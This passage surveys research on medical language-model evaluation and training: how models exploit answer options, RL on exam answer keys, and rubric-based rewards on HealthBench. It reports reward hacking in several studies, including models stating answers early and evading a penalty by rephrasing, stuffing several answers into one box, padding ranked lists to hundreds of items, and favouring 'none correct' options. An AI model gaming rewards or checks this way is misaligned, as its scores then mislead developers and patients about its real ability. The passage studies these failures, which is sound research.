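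Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in every question with "no other option is correct". In four-option questions, this removed the right answer a quarter of the time. In the options-only test, the change cut reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they often assumed it was a trick question. They chose it more selectively after reasoning about the actual question, but a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still recognised only 58% of the cases where the right answer was missing.

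These results matter for reinforcement learning because many reasoning models were trained with it. If training makes a model better at working backwards from a list of answers, its exam score will rise even if it diagnoses no better. But Raman and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning causes the difference.

Their accuracy comparison also covers only questions whose free-text answers a program can grade. They removed questions that refer to their own answer options, then those the program couldn't grade. The program compares numbers and algebraic expressions, so few questions about diagnoses can have qualified. The question about the two courts dropped out of the comparison because its answer is a reason, which the program can't grade.

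### Medical exams without their options

Studies of medical exams use judge models to grade written answers, so they can include questions whose answer is a diagnosis. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 questions from three exam benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. With four options per question, that is an average exploitation gap of about 0.19, almost the same as in the worked example. Accuracy fell most for Google's two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Medical training may have taught them to rely on options, although the smaller model's drop was close to average on MedBullets, the most recent of the three benchmarks.

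The 31-point fall probably overstates the effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, presumably including some that fail the cover-up test. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which converts one of the same exams into open-ended training questions, excludes questions that ask for an exception or the least likely option. A written answer can also be medically reasonable but differ from the exam's answer key. An expert who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 49, but this mainly shows the judge was good at comparing answers with the key.

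*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test in this respect. It kept only written cases that ask for a diagnosis and had two general practitioners review them, leaving 1,387. Models scored 10 to 26 points lower without the answer options. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a similar fall in diagnosis scores, from an average of 76.9% to 57.0% across seven models.

In Mohamed and colleagues' study, GPT-4o diagnosed 67.5% of cases correctly from a full written record without options, so their results don't support their conclusion that most of the models' accuracy comes from exploiting the answer choices. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 31.6% when it had to collect the facts by questioning a simulated patient. Across 15 models, having to ask lowered accuracy by 13 to 39 points. The facts that an exam writer supplies may therefore help models more than the options do. Doctors also find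 this questioning hard. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians averaged 48% in the same kind of interview, against 27% for five models.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered about 26,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and tested 21 models. They made four kinds of change:

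- Where each option stood for a combination of numbered statements, the model had to list the true statements itself.
- Where one option read "C and D are correct", they removed it and asked for all the correct answers.
- In other questions, "none of the answers is correct" took the place of the right answer.
- Questions that made sense alone became open-ended.

Across the first three kinds combined, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. It averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions.

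Exploitation does not explain all of the losses, because some of the new tasks are harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. The open-ended scores are uncertain because the judge model agreed with medical experts much less (Cohen's kappa of 0.65) than the experts agreed with one another (0.92, after the researchers excluded one outlier).

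One small medical model, MediPhi, instead gained 3.8 points on the altered Polish questions. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to its tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct". That option was always right in the substituted questions, so a check meant to detect gaming rewarded a different bias.

### Where the format takes effect

A list of options can also lower a score. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the 60 triage cases to three fairly small models and changed only whether the prompt ended with an instruction to choose a letter. In free text, Gemma 3 4B scored 17 points higher, the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 10 points lower, and Qwen3-8B scored 7 points lower, although the Qwen difference could easily be chance.

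The researchers then looked for where the format affected the models' internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into features that people can often interpret, and trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from those features. The classifiers did this almost perfectly in both formats while a model was reading the case. At the position just before the model chose its letter, the medical features the researchers identified were inactive, and features linked to the answer instructions dominated. They concluded that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects an answer, after it has read the case.

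Part of that result follows from the design. The models process text from left to right, and the instruction came after the case, so it could not change how they represented the case. The emergency signal also weakened before free-text answers, and manipulating features linked to the format changed at most 2 of Gemma 4B's 60 letter answers. The internal evidence therefore doesn't establish a cause.

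A simpler experiment provides more persuasive evidence for one model, Gemma 4B. The researchers reassigned the four answers to the four letters in all 23 other ways. Gemma 4B's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score of 71.7%. Under the original labels, it had kept choosing a visit in the next few weeks for patients who needed one within two days. It could evidently do better on these cases and was losing points when it converted its answer to a letter. Reassigning the letters made little difference to the other two models.

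The effect of answer format also varies among larger models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three leading models recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in every free-text answer, but in at most 24% of answers when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Across all 60 cases, however, requiring a letter raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 84.4% for the same patient messages. Some of that increase may come from scoring, because about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check, and the judges had to reduce each of these answers to one letter. The researchers have withdrawn their earlier general claim that natural conversation rescues triage performance.

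### The case for keeping the options

Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. The model then has to match the answer it has already reached to the list of options. This is harder to arrange with models that always reason before responding, because they can reason again when the options appear. But some models, such as Qwen3, let the user switch reasoning off for the final choice.

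A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can also be using knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the chains of thought that models wrote when they saw only the options. Some models inferred the missing question, which the researchers consider less of a problem than using a shallow shortcut. Models may also have memorised the questions. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone. But every model gave most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the scores.

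Research on human students is divided as well. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites a review that found that answer format affects what a test measures less than people tend to think. It also cites educators who worry that practising on many past papers makes students better at eliminating options but not at diagnosis. This worry applies even more to a model trained on thousands of exam questions.

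A badly designed test can understate what a model knows. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier version of the Polish test included a sample answer in its instructions, which made some models more likely to choose that letter. They removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. The medical model Meditron3-70B's score rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. This makes training results harder to interpret, because a model could gain nearly 40 percentage points simply by learning how to give its answer.

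### Checks on an exam gain

Suppose training raises a model's score on four-option questions from 75% to 90%. The exam score can't distinguish between the two outcomes below.

| Model | With options | Without options | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 60% | 0.05 |
| After training, free-text ability unchanged | 90% | 60% | 0.20 |
| After training, free-text ability improved | 90% | 80% | 0.05 |

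A researcher can run several checks before counting the 15 points as a gain in medicine or law. Each check requires the model from both before and after training.

1. **Remove the options.** Use only questions that pass the cover-up test, grade the written answers and compare the exploitation gap before and after training.
2. **Fix the output format.** Give both models clear instructions without a sample answer, and restrict them to valid letters, so that learning the format doesn't count as learning the subject.
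3. **Hide the question.** If accuracy on the options alone has risen, the model may have become better at taking tests.
4. **Delay the options.** Let the model reason about the question first, and report that score separately.
5. **Shuffle the options.** A gain that disappears when the answers change places depended on the layout. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a version of this check, along with one that removes the patient's description and adds an option for "not enough information".
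6. **Remove the right answer.** Put "none of the other answers" in its place, and mix in questions where that option is wrong, to catch models like MediPhi. An expert has to check the altered questions. When *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* applied this change to 100 questions from a medical benchmark, only 68 made it into the test set after a clinician's review. A correct choice here still doesn't show that the model knows the missing answer.
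7. **Withhold some of the facts.** Make the model ask for them, and have physicians or lawyers grade a sample of its written answers without treating the exam key as the only acceptable one.

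## Training on medical exam answers

The simplest reward for medical training takes a few lines of code. The model reads a case and its answer options, writes out its reasoning and ends with the letter of its chosen option. A program returns 1 if the letter matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. There is no judge model to exploit, and tens of thousands of exam questions with answer keys are free to download.

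The main weakness of training on multiple-choice answers is that it rewards lucky guesses. If a model guesses blindly on a four-option question and GRPO samples eight answers, about two will match the key. When two match, each gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real solution to a mathematics problem that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses.

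### Med-RLVR

Microsoft Research published an early test of this reward, *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in February 2025. *MED-RLVR* used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplified, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The training set was 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, in a version with more than four options per question. The right letter earned 1, a wrong letter earned 0, and a response that did not put its reasoning and answer in separate marked blocks earned −1.

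For comparison, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to imitate the correct answers to the same questions. The two models did about equally well on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, but the model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned shortcuts, while reinforcement learning had produced reasoning that carries over to other questions.

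The experiment can't establish that. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately, so the 8 points may come only from reasoning before answering. A model fine-tuned on written reasoning would have been a fairer comparison. The second test is also multiple choice, and its score depends on matching a letter, as *Medmarks* (2026) describes. Any skill at working backwards from the options would therefore help on both tests.

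The researchers also read what the model wrote during training, and they divide the run into six stages:

1. The model gives brief answers and ignores the layout, although it can already reason a little.
2. It follows the layout but is long-winded.
3. It follows the layout and reasons more concisely.
4. It gives away the answer at the start of the reasoning block, with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C", and justifies it afterwards. The reasoning becomes much shorter.
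5. It moves its step-by-step reasoning in front of the reasoning block. In one example, the block itself contains only the words "Obstruction of the cystic duct".
6. It puts the reasoning back in the block, in a shorter form, but still gives some answers away early.

One of their examples concerns a man with chest pain, high blood pressure and asthma, who needs another drug besides aspirin. At stage 3 the model recommended clopidogrel and a beta-blocker, then dismissed the other options one by one in nearly identical words, including propranolol, which is itself a beta-blocker. It never mentioned the asthma, a standard reason to avoid propranolol. By stage 6 it recommended clopidogrel in a couple of sentences without discussing the alternatives. A reward based only on the final answer letter does not penalize these flaws in the explanation.

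Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried penalising early answers, but the model phrased them differently. Subtracting points for wrong letters made early answers more common and slightly lowered accuracy. They saw similar behaviour in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They also found no sign of the self-checking that others had reported in models trained on mathematics and code, and the reasoning was much shorter. They tentatively suggest that exam questions demand less reasoning.

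### Later exam-trained models

Two months before Med-RLVR, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, removed the multiple-choice options before training. They started with 192,000 exam questions and discarded those that were too easy or had no unique answer. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as 40,000 open questions and also checked the model's answers. In a hand-checked sample from the reinforcement-learning stage, 94.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts were right, compared with 74.5% for a program that searched for the exact answer text.

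Half of the questions were used in a supervised stage, in which the model learned to imitate long chains of thought that GPT-4o had revised until they reached the right answer. The other half were used for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer after reasoning and 0 for a response without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score rose from 58.7% to 69.0% after the first stage and to 72.6% after the second, so reinforcement learning accounted for about a quarter of the gain. Fine-tuning on the correct options without chains of thought raised the score to only 60.0%.

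In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaMed from Llama-3.1 models using GRPO, with no supervised stage. The reward was 1 for choosing the correct answer letter and 0 otherwise. They used all of MedQA's training questions and about 9,000 from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. They left out PubMedQA because adding it lowered average accuracy. Its training answers come from a program that looks for negations in research abstracts, and answers that are easy to produce are of little use for training if they are unreliable or too easy to learn from.

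KMed-31B, a 2026 successor from the Korean company NAVER, is built on a much stronger base model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. Its developers trained separate copies on different kinds of medical task, then trained one model to combine their skills. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the exam and diagnosis copies received a reward of 1 when their answer text matched the reference. For diagnoses, a judge model also accepted the reference answer in different words.

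The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. HuatuoGPT-o1's gains include the effect of its supervised stage, and KMed-31B's include the effect of training on medical conversations. MedXpertQA is a harder exam benchmark with about ten options per question, and HuatuoGPT-o1's scores on it come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Starting model | Questions with checkable answers | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
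|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 40,000, mostly without options | 58.7 → 72.6 | 13.0 → 16.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 40,000, mostly without options | 78.4 → 83.3 | 21.3 → 26.4 |
| AlphaMed 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 19,178, with options | 58.7 → 76.2 | 13.0 → 22.1 |
| AlphaMed 70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 19,178, with options | 78.4 → 87.5 | 21.3 → 32.6 |
| KMed-31B, thinking off | Gemma-4-31B-IT | About 38,000, some with options | 93.1 → 94.4 | 53.9 → 56.3 |
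| KMed-31B, thinking on | Gemma-4-31B-IT | About 28,500, some with options | 94.4 → 94.4 | 58.6 → 58.6 |

The gains for the 8-billion-parameter models are probably overstated, because other researchers measured a much higher score for the starting model. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports 69.5% on MedQA for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.9%. Both put HuatuoGPT-o1-8B only about 1.3 points higher, not 14. Against those baselines, AlphaMed's 76.2% would be a gain of 5 to 7 points. Differences in prompts and answer extraction could explain the discrepancy, as they did for Meditron3-70B on the Polish exams. General-purpose models have also caught up. In *MedPRMBench*'s tests, Qwen3-8B scored 74.2%, more than any of the medical models of similar size.

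KMed-31B's results suggest one reason why gains shrink in newer models. With thinking off, meaning that the model doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, training closed almost all of the gap to the starting model's thinking mode on MedQA and about half of it on MedXpertQA. With thinking on, exam scores hardly changed. The training may mostly have given the model abilities with thinking off that it already had with thinking on. But the same recipe raised Qwen3.8-27B's MedXpertQA score by about 2 points with thinking on, so this can't be the full explanation.

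### Changing the answer format

If exam training improves medical ability, the gain should remain when the answer options are removed. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from four exam benchmarks, including MedQA and MedXpertQA. Models answered in three formats, which were multiple choice, short free answers and ranked lists of possible answers. The ranked lists are closer to how doctors record the diagnoses they are considering. A language model converted the questions to open-ended form and dropped those that made no sense without options. A judge model graded the free answers and counted a list as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

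The researchers tested existing models, including a 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed, and trained several of their own on AlphaMed's questions. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Options | Free answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Starting model, told to reason first | 31.2 | 43.4 | 48.5 |
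| AlphaMed | 40.5 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with options | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Imitation of correct reasoning, with options | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on free answers | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on lists, with a judge | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 |

The starting model scored 13.4% with options, below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to give its answer in a usable form. The researchers' own option-trained model scored 26 points higher than that, but only 8 points higher than the starting model told to reason first. A little of this gain carried over to free answers, where the trained model gained 3 points. None carried over to lists, where it did worse than the starting model told to reason first.

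AlphaMed scored far lower on free answers than the model it started from. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that its longer training or lack of a layout reward may be responsible. Their own experiments don't support either explanation, because neither doubling the training nor removing the layout reward made much difference. AlphaMed probably hadn't lost its medical knowledge, since telling it to reason first raised its free-answer score to 24.5%, and further training on free answers raised it to 38.4%. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 3.8% on free answers despite having trained on open questions, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to its own response format.

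The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning generalises across formats better than imitation, but their results support this only for models trained on lists. Among models trained with answer options, imitation did at least as well in every column. The imitation-trained model had the advantage of copying a stronger model's reasoning. Its list score should also be given much less weight, because its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer.

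Rewarding written answers gives models new ways to game the reward. The free-answer reward was 1 if the reference text appeared anywhere in the response, and the model learned to put several answers in the box meant for one. For lists, one reward was 1/r, where r is the position of the first correct item. A correct answer in fourth place still earned 0.25, so adding guesses to the end of a list could raise the reward but never lower it. Some models trained with list rewards wrote more than 700 items on average. A judge with a simplified prompt rewarded vague or grouped answers, and the average value of 1/r under the proper judge fell from 48.7% to 26.2%.

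Training on written answers can also fail. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used the same 10,178 MedQA questions with the answer text as the target, and Qwen2.5-7B's training collapsed in every configuration.

Some answers marked wrong on an exam are medically acceptable. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked 1,149 of one model's answer lists against a version of MedQA for which experts had recorded several valid answers. The official answer appeared word for word in 233 lists. Another 43 lacked it but contained an answer that the experts accepted. Training with the original key would have treated those 43 as failures.

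### Recall or reasoning

Medical exam questions test both memory and reasoning. Naming the test that confirms rabies takes one fact, while working out why a mechanic repairing a tractor has contracted pupils, a wheeze and shortness of breath means combining several clues. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of question and applied it to 11 benchmarks. It labelled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. Their version of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 56.9% on knowledge questions and 44.8% on reasoning questions.

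The division is rough. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, but a model that used only word count reached 72%, so the "reasoning-heavy" label partly reflects length. The 12-point gap was also measured on a finished model, so it doesn't show which ability training had improved.

The same researchers trained BioMed-R1 partly by reinforcement learning on 7,627 reasoning-heavy questions, and its scores on factual questions rose too. Training on complicated cases is unlikely to have added many of the unrelated facts that the factual questions test. More likely, the model already contained those facts and became better at retrieving them.

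AlphaMed's training results support the same conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 15.5 points on MedQA from 1,200 questions, compared with 17.5 from all 19,178. In another run, Liu and colleagues used only questions that the starting model had answered correctly five times out of five. The resulting model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, even though such questions contain few facts that the starting model didn't already know. Liu and colleagues warn that high scores reached without difficult training questions may not reflect real reasoning ability.

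Some evidence suggests that reasoning improved. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points on average when the model wrote long chains of thought, but only 1.1 when it answered directly. AlphaMed also gained 9 to 11 points on MedXpertQA, where experts labelled about three-quarters of the questions as testing reasoning. But these tests were multiple choice, so a wider exploitation gap could account for some of the gains.

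Thapa and colleagues tried a more direct test of reasoning. They started each response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. Accuracy for MedReason, a medical model trained by imitation, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Models trained with reinforcement learning and larger general-purpose models lost less accuracy. This may show that reinforcement learning helps a model correct itself, but the models differed in other ways too.

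The evidence is strongest that training on medical exam answers helps a model recall facts it had already learned and handle the exam format. The evidence that this training improves clinical reasoning is weaker.

### Verifiers that search the literature

A verifier can look up facts that a model never learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model called Med-TIV to judge whether another model's reasoning about a medical question contains an error. It can search PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, read the results and search again before giving its verdict.

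The model was trained by reinforcement learning on 20,000 reasoning traces per round, half correct and half incorrect. It received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format. The algorithm was a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Nobody had to mark the individual steps or show the model what to search for.

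Med-TIV is a verifier that filters another model's answers without changing that model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 32 answers to each question, Med-TIV discarded those it judged faulty, and the most common remaining answer became the final one. This raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% for a single answer to 75.3%. A majority vote without the verifier reached 66.4%, so the verifier added about 9 points. It added only 1.4 points for AlphaMed and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-32B. On MedXpertQA, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.2% to 16.0%, where guessing would score about 10%.

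Search helped surprisingly little. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's MedQA score to 69.6%, and one with search raised it to 70.5%. An 8-billion-parameter verifier may already have the facts needed for most MedQA questions. Search might matter more for rare diseases or recent treatments, but the researchers note that their collection of texts may not cover these well. After training, Med-TIV needs no answer key, so developers could use it on cases that nobody has graded, but the published tests cover only exam questions.

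### Current exam scores

MedQA no longer separates the leading models. The table shows scores with thinking on from the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, published in November 2026.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95.1 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 94.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.3 | 44.0 |
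| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 92.3 | 38.6 |

The top three are 0.2 points apart on MedQA, a difference of about three questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise found that the four best models in their own tests were statistically indistinguishable. Across four medical benchmarks, all twelve models in their main comparison answered the same 47% of questions correctly. MedQA can still show gains in small models, but a model that starts at 94% has little room to show improvement.

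Other medical exams are further from saturation. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models beat the 87% expert score on MedQA by almost 8 points, but on MedMCQA they scored 83.8%, below the expert score of 90%.

MedXpertQA still separates frontier models. With about 2,450 questions, the margin of error on each score is roughly 2 points, so Gemini's 9-point lead over Claude is too large to be sampling error, while Claude's lead over GPT-5.6-sol is borderline. On HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, Claude scored 42.3% and Gemini 23.1%, so the best model on difficult exam questions isn't necessarily the best at talking to patients.

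## Rewarding open-ended clinical answers

Someone who writes to a chatbot about chest pain may need to know how urgent it is, which symptoms would make it an emergency and what to tell a doctor. No answer key covers all of that, and two good replies can be worded very differently. Training on exam answers doesn't seem to teach models to write such replies. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the exam-trained models HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and AlphaMed-7B on difficult health conversations, and both scored zero.

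For these conversations, researchers use rubric rewards, with a judge model marking about a dozen criteria per reply.

### HealthBench

Most of the experiments use HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations for a model to continue, and physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

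Each conversation has its own criteria, with positive points for things a reply should do and negative points for mistakes. Wang and colleagues reproduce some of the criteria for a message from someone who has had severe mood swings every day since giving birth a month earlier. A reply earns 10 points for advising them to contact emergency services if they have thoughts of harming themselves or others, 10 for suggesting an appointment with a doctor and 6 for suggesting that they track their symptoms. It loses 10 points if it leaves out the advice about emergency services, so including that sentence raises the score by 20 points compared with omitting it.

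The score is a share of the points available:

score = total points of the criteria met / total of all positive points

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as a training reward but counts negative scores as 0. A dangerous reply can then earn the same reward as a merely useless one, and the model can't learn the difference through GRPO.

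HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1. The benchmark also includes physicians' own verdicts on whether replies meet criteria, so researchers can compare a judge with them. They use a measure called F1, which for the verdict "met" is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In Ye and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and the open model Qwen3-32B scored 0.670. If the two verdicts were equally common and the judge wrongly chose each one equally often, 0.709 would mean agreement on 71% of verdicts, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges do much better at comparing a short answer with a reference. But physicians also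 disagree with one another about these criteria, so a judge can't achieve a perfect score.

### A worked example

A 58-year-old writes that their chest has felt tight on the stairs for two days and asks which antacid to take. The table applies five invented criteria to three possible replies.

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply | Long reply with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
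| Tells the patient to see a doctor today | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that call for an ambulance | +7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other illnesses and medicines | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests keeping a record of symptoms | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the cause is probably heartburn | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 17/25 = 0.68 | 25/25 = 1.00 | 17/25 = 0.68 |

The long reply scores much higher than the short one, but the patient should do the same thing after reading either. The doctor they see today will ask about medicines anyway. The patient may be worse off with the long reply if the urgent advice comes in the eighth paragraph.

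The third reply loses 8 points for its false reassurance and earns them back with extra advice. It ties with the short reply, although its first sentence may persuade the patient to stay at home.

Suppose GRPO samples the short reply twice and each of the other two once. The long reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three samples get −0.58, so training discourages the good short reply exactly as much as the third reply, which gives false reassurance. A heavier penalty of −20 points would separate them by lowering the third reply's score to 0.20. The long reply would still score highest unless another criterion deducted points for padding.

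### Four training experiments

Gunjal and colleagues showed in 2025 that scoring answers against a list of criteria can serve as a reward. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o turned each reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best method gave the judge the whole list and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on scores from a judge without criteria.

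A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

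Showing the judge a reference answer added 8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4. Criteria written by physicians did about as well as criteria a model derived from a good answer, which matters because physicians' time is expensive. In a separate comparison, removing the criteria about mistakes made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to penalise.

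Ye and colleagues used physicians' criteria directly to reward answers. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset, with the model grading its own replies as it learned. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 14.7 to 50.0, while GPT-5 scored 46.2. When a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B graded the replies instead, the score reached 44.6. Grading took up much of the computation. Each step used 32 conversations, with four replies to each and about 11 criteria per conversation, so the judge had to give about 1,400 verdicts per step.

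Wang and colleagues' method, ORBIT, trains models on conversations for which no physician had written criteria. It retrieves HealthBench criteria for similar cases, again from outside the Hard subset, and gives them to DeepSeek-R1, which writes new ones. Training on 2,000 dialogues raised the score of the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5, and training on 28,000 raised it to 37.3.

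Some of that gain may not require reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also trained the same model to imitate replies that a larger medical model, Baichuan-M2, wrote for the 2,000 dialogues. On 200 test conversations, imitation added 6.3 points and ORBIT added 11.1. The 4.7-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.5, so it could be due to chance. Imitation can also make a model much worse. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to copy HealthBench's ideal replies without reasoning, its score fell from 19.9 to almost zero.

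Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, tried to get more out of fewer questions. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed. The judge then marked each criterion as correct, missing or wrong:

reward = (number correct − number wrong) / number of criteria

An error therefore lost more points than an omission. If all eight sampled replies earned the same reward, the judge compared them in pairs, once in each order, and training used only the preferences that held in both orders. Very long replies also lost points.

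Training on 5,166 prompts raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench Hard from 6.3 to 38.98. Using one model's criteria with yes-or-no marking gave scores of 24 to 26. Requiring agreement among three models raised the score to 32.7, adding penalties for errors raised it to 36.4, and then comparing tied replies raised it to 38.98.

That is 1.7 points more than ORBIT achieved with over five times as many dialogues. The lead is too small to mean much, since each result comes from a single training run and the ConRub-Med model's scores ranged from 37.9 to 40.0 in repeated tests. The reduction in data is more interesting, although four large models had to work on the criteria for every question.

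### Resemblance between training and test

A model that learns to score well with its training judge may also score well with a similar test judge without giving better advice. The table compares the judges in the four experiments.

| Experiment | Training judge | Test judge | What clinicians checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Neither model's replies |
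| Ye and colleagues | The model itself | GPT-4.1 | Neither model's replies |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 | Criteria and a judge's verdicts, for 60 cases |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Criteria, for 17 questions |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing, so their scores could partly reflect a model that learned what GPT-4o-mini rewards rather than how to give better answers. In the other three experiments, the gain remained when a judge from a different company scored the answers. These judges often disagree. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own replies 28.8 on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-4.1 gave them 14.7. Wang and colleagues found that their training judge and GPT-4.1 agreed on individual criteria with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.415. If the models had learned only the training judge's quirks, their scores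 under GPT-4.1 would probably not have risen so much.

The criteria used in training can also resemble those used in the test. Ye and colleagues trained on criteria from HealthBench, the same benchmark they tested on, and ORBIT used HealthBench criteria as examples for generating new ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the examples, the score after 200 training steps fell from 17.9 to 10.7. The examples may have helped because physicians' criteria lead to better medicine, or because they reveal what HealthBench rewards. A more elaborate method, which took its examples from four language models, did about as well as physicians' examples after 140 steps, so HealthBench's own criteria aren't essential. But reusing them costs an estimated $50 per thousand new criteria, compared with $4,000 for the alternative.

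ConRub-Med provides the best evidence that gains do not come from tailoring the training to the test. Its criteria came from proposals by three models, and Zhu and colleagues found no overlap between their prompts and those in HealthBench Hard.

### Longer replies and missed errors

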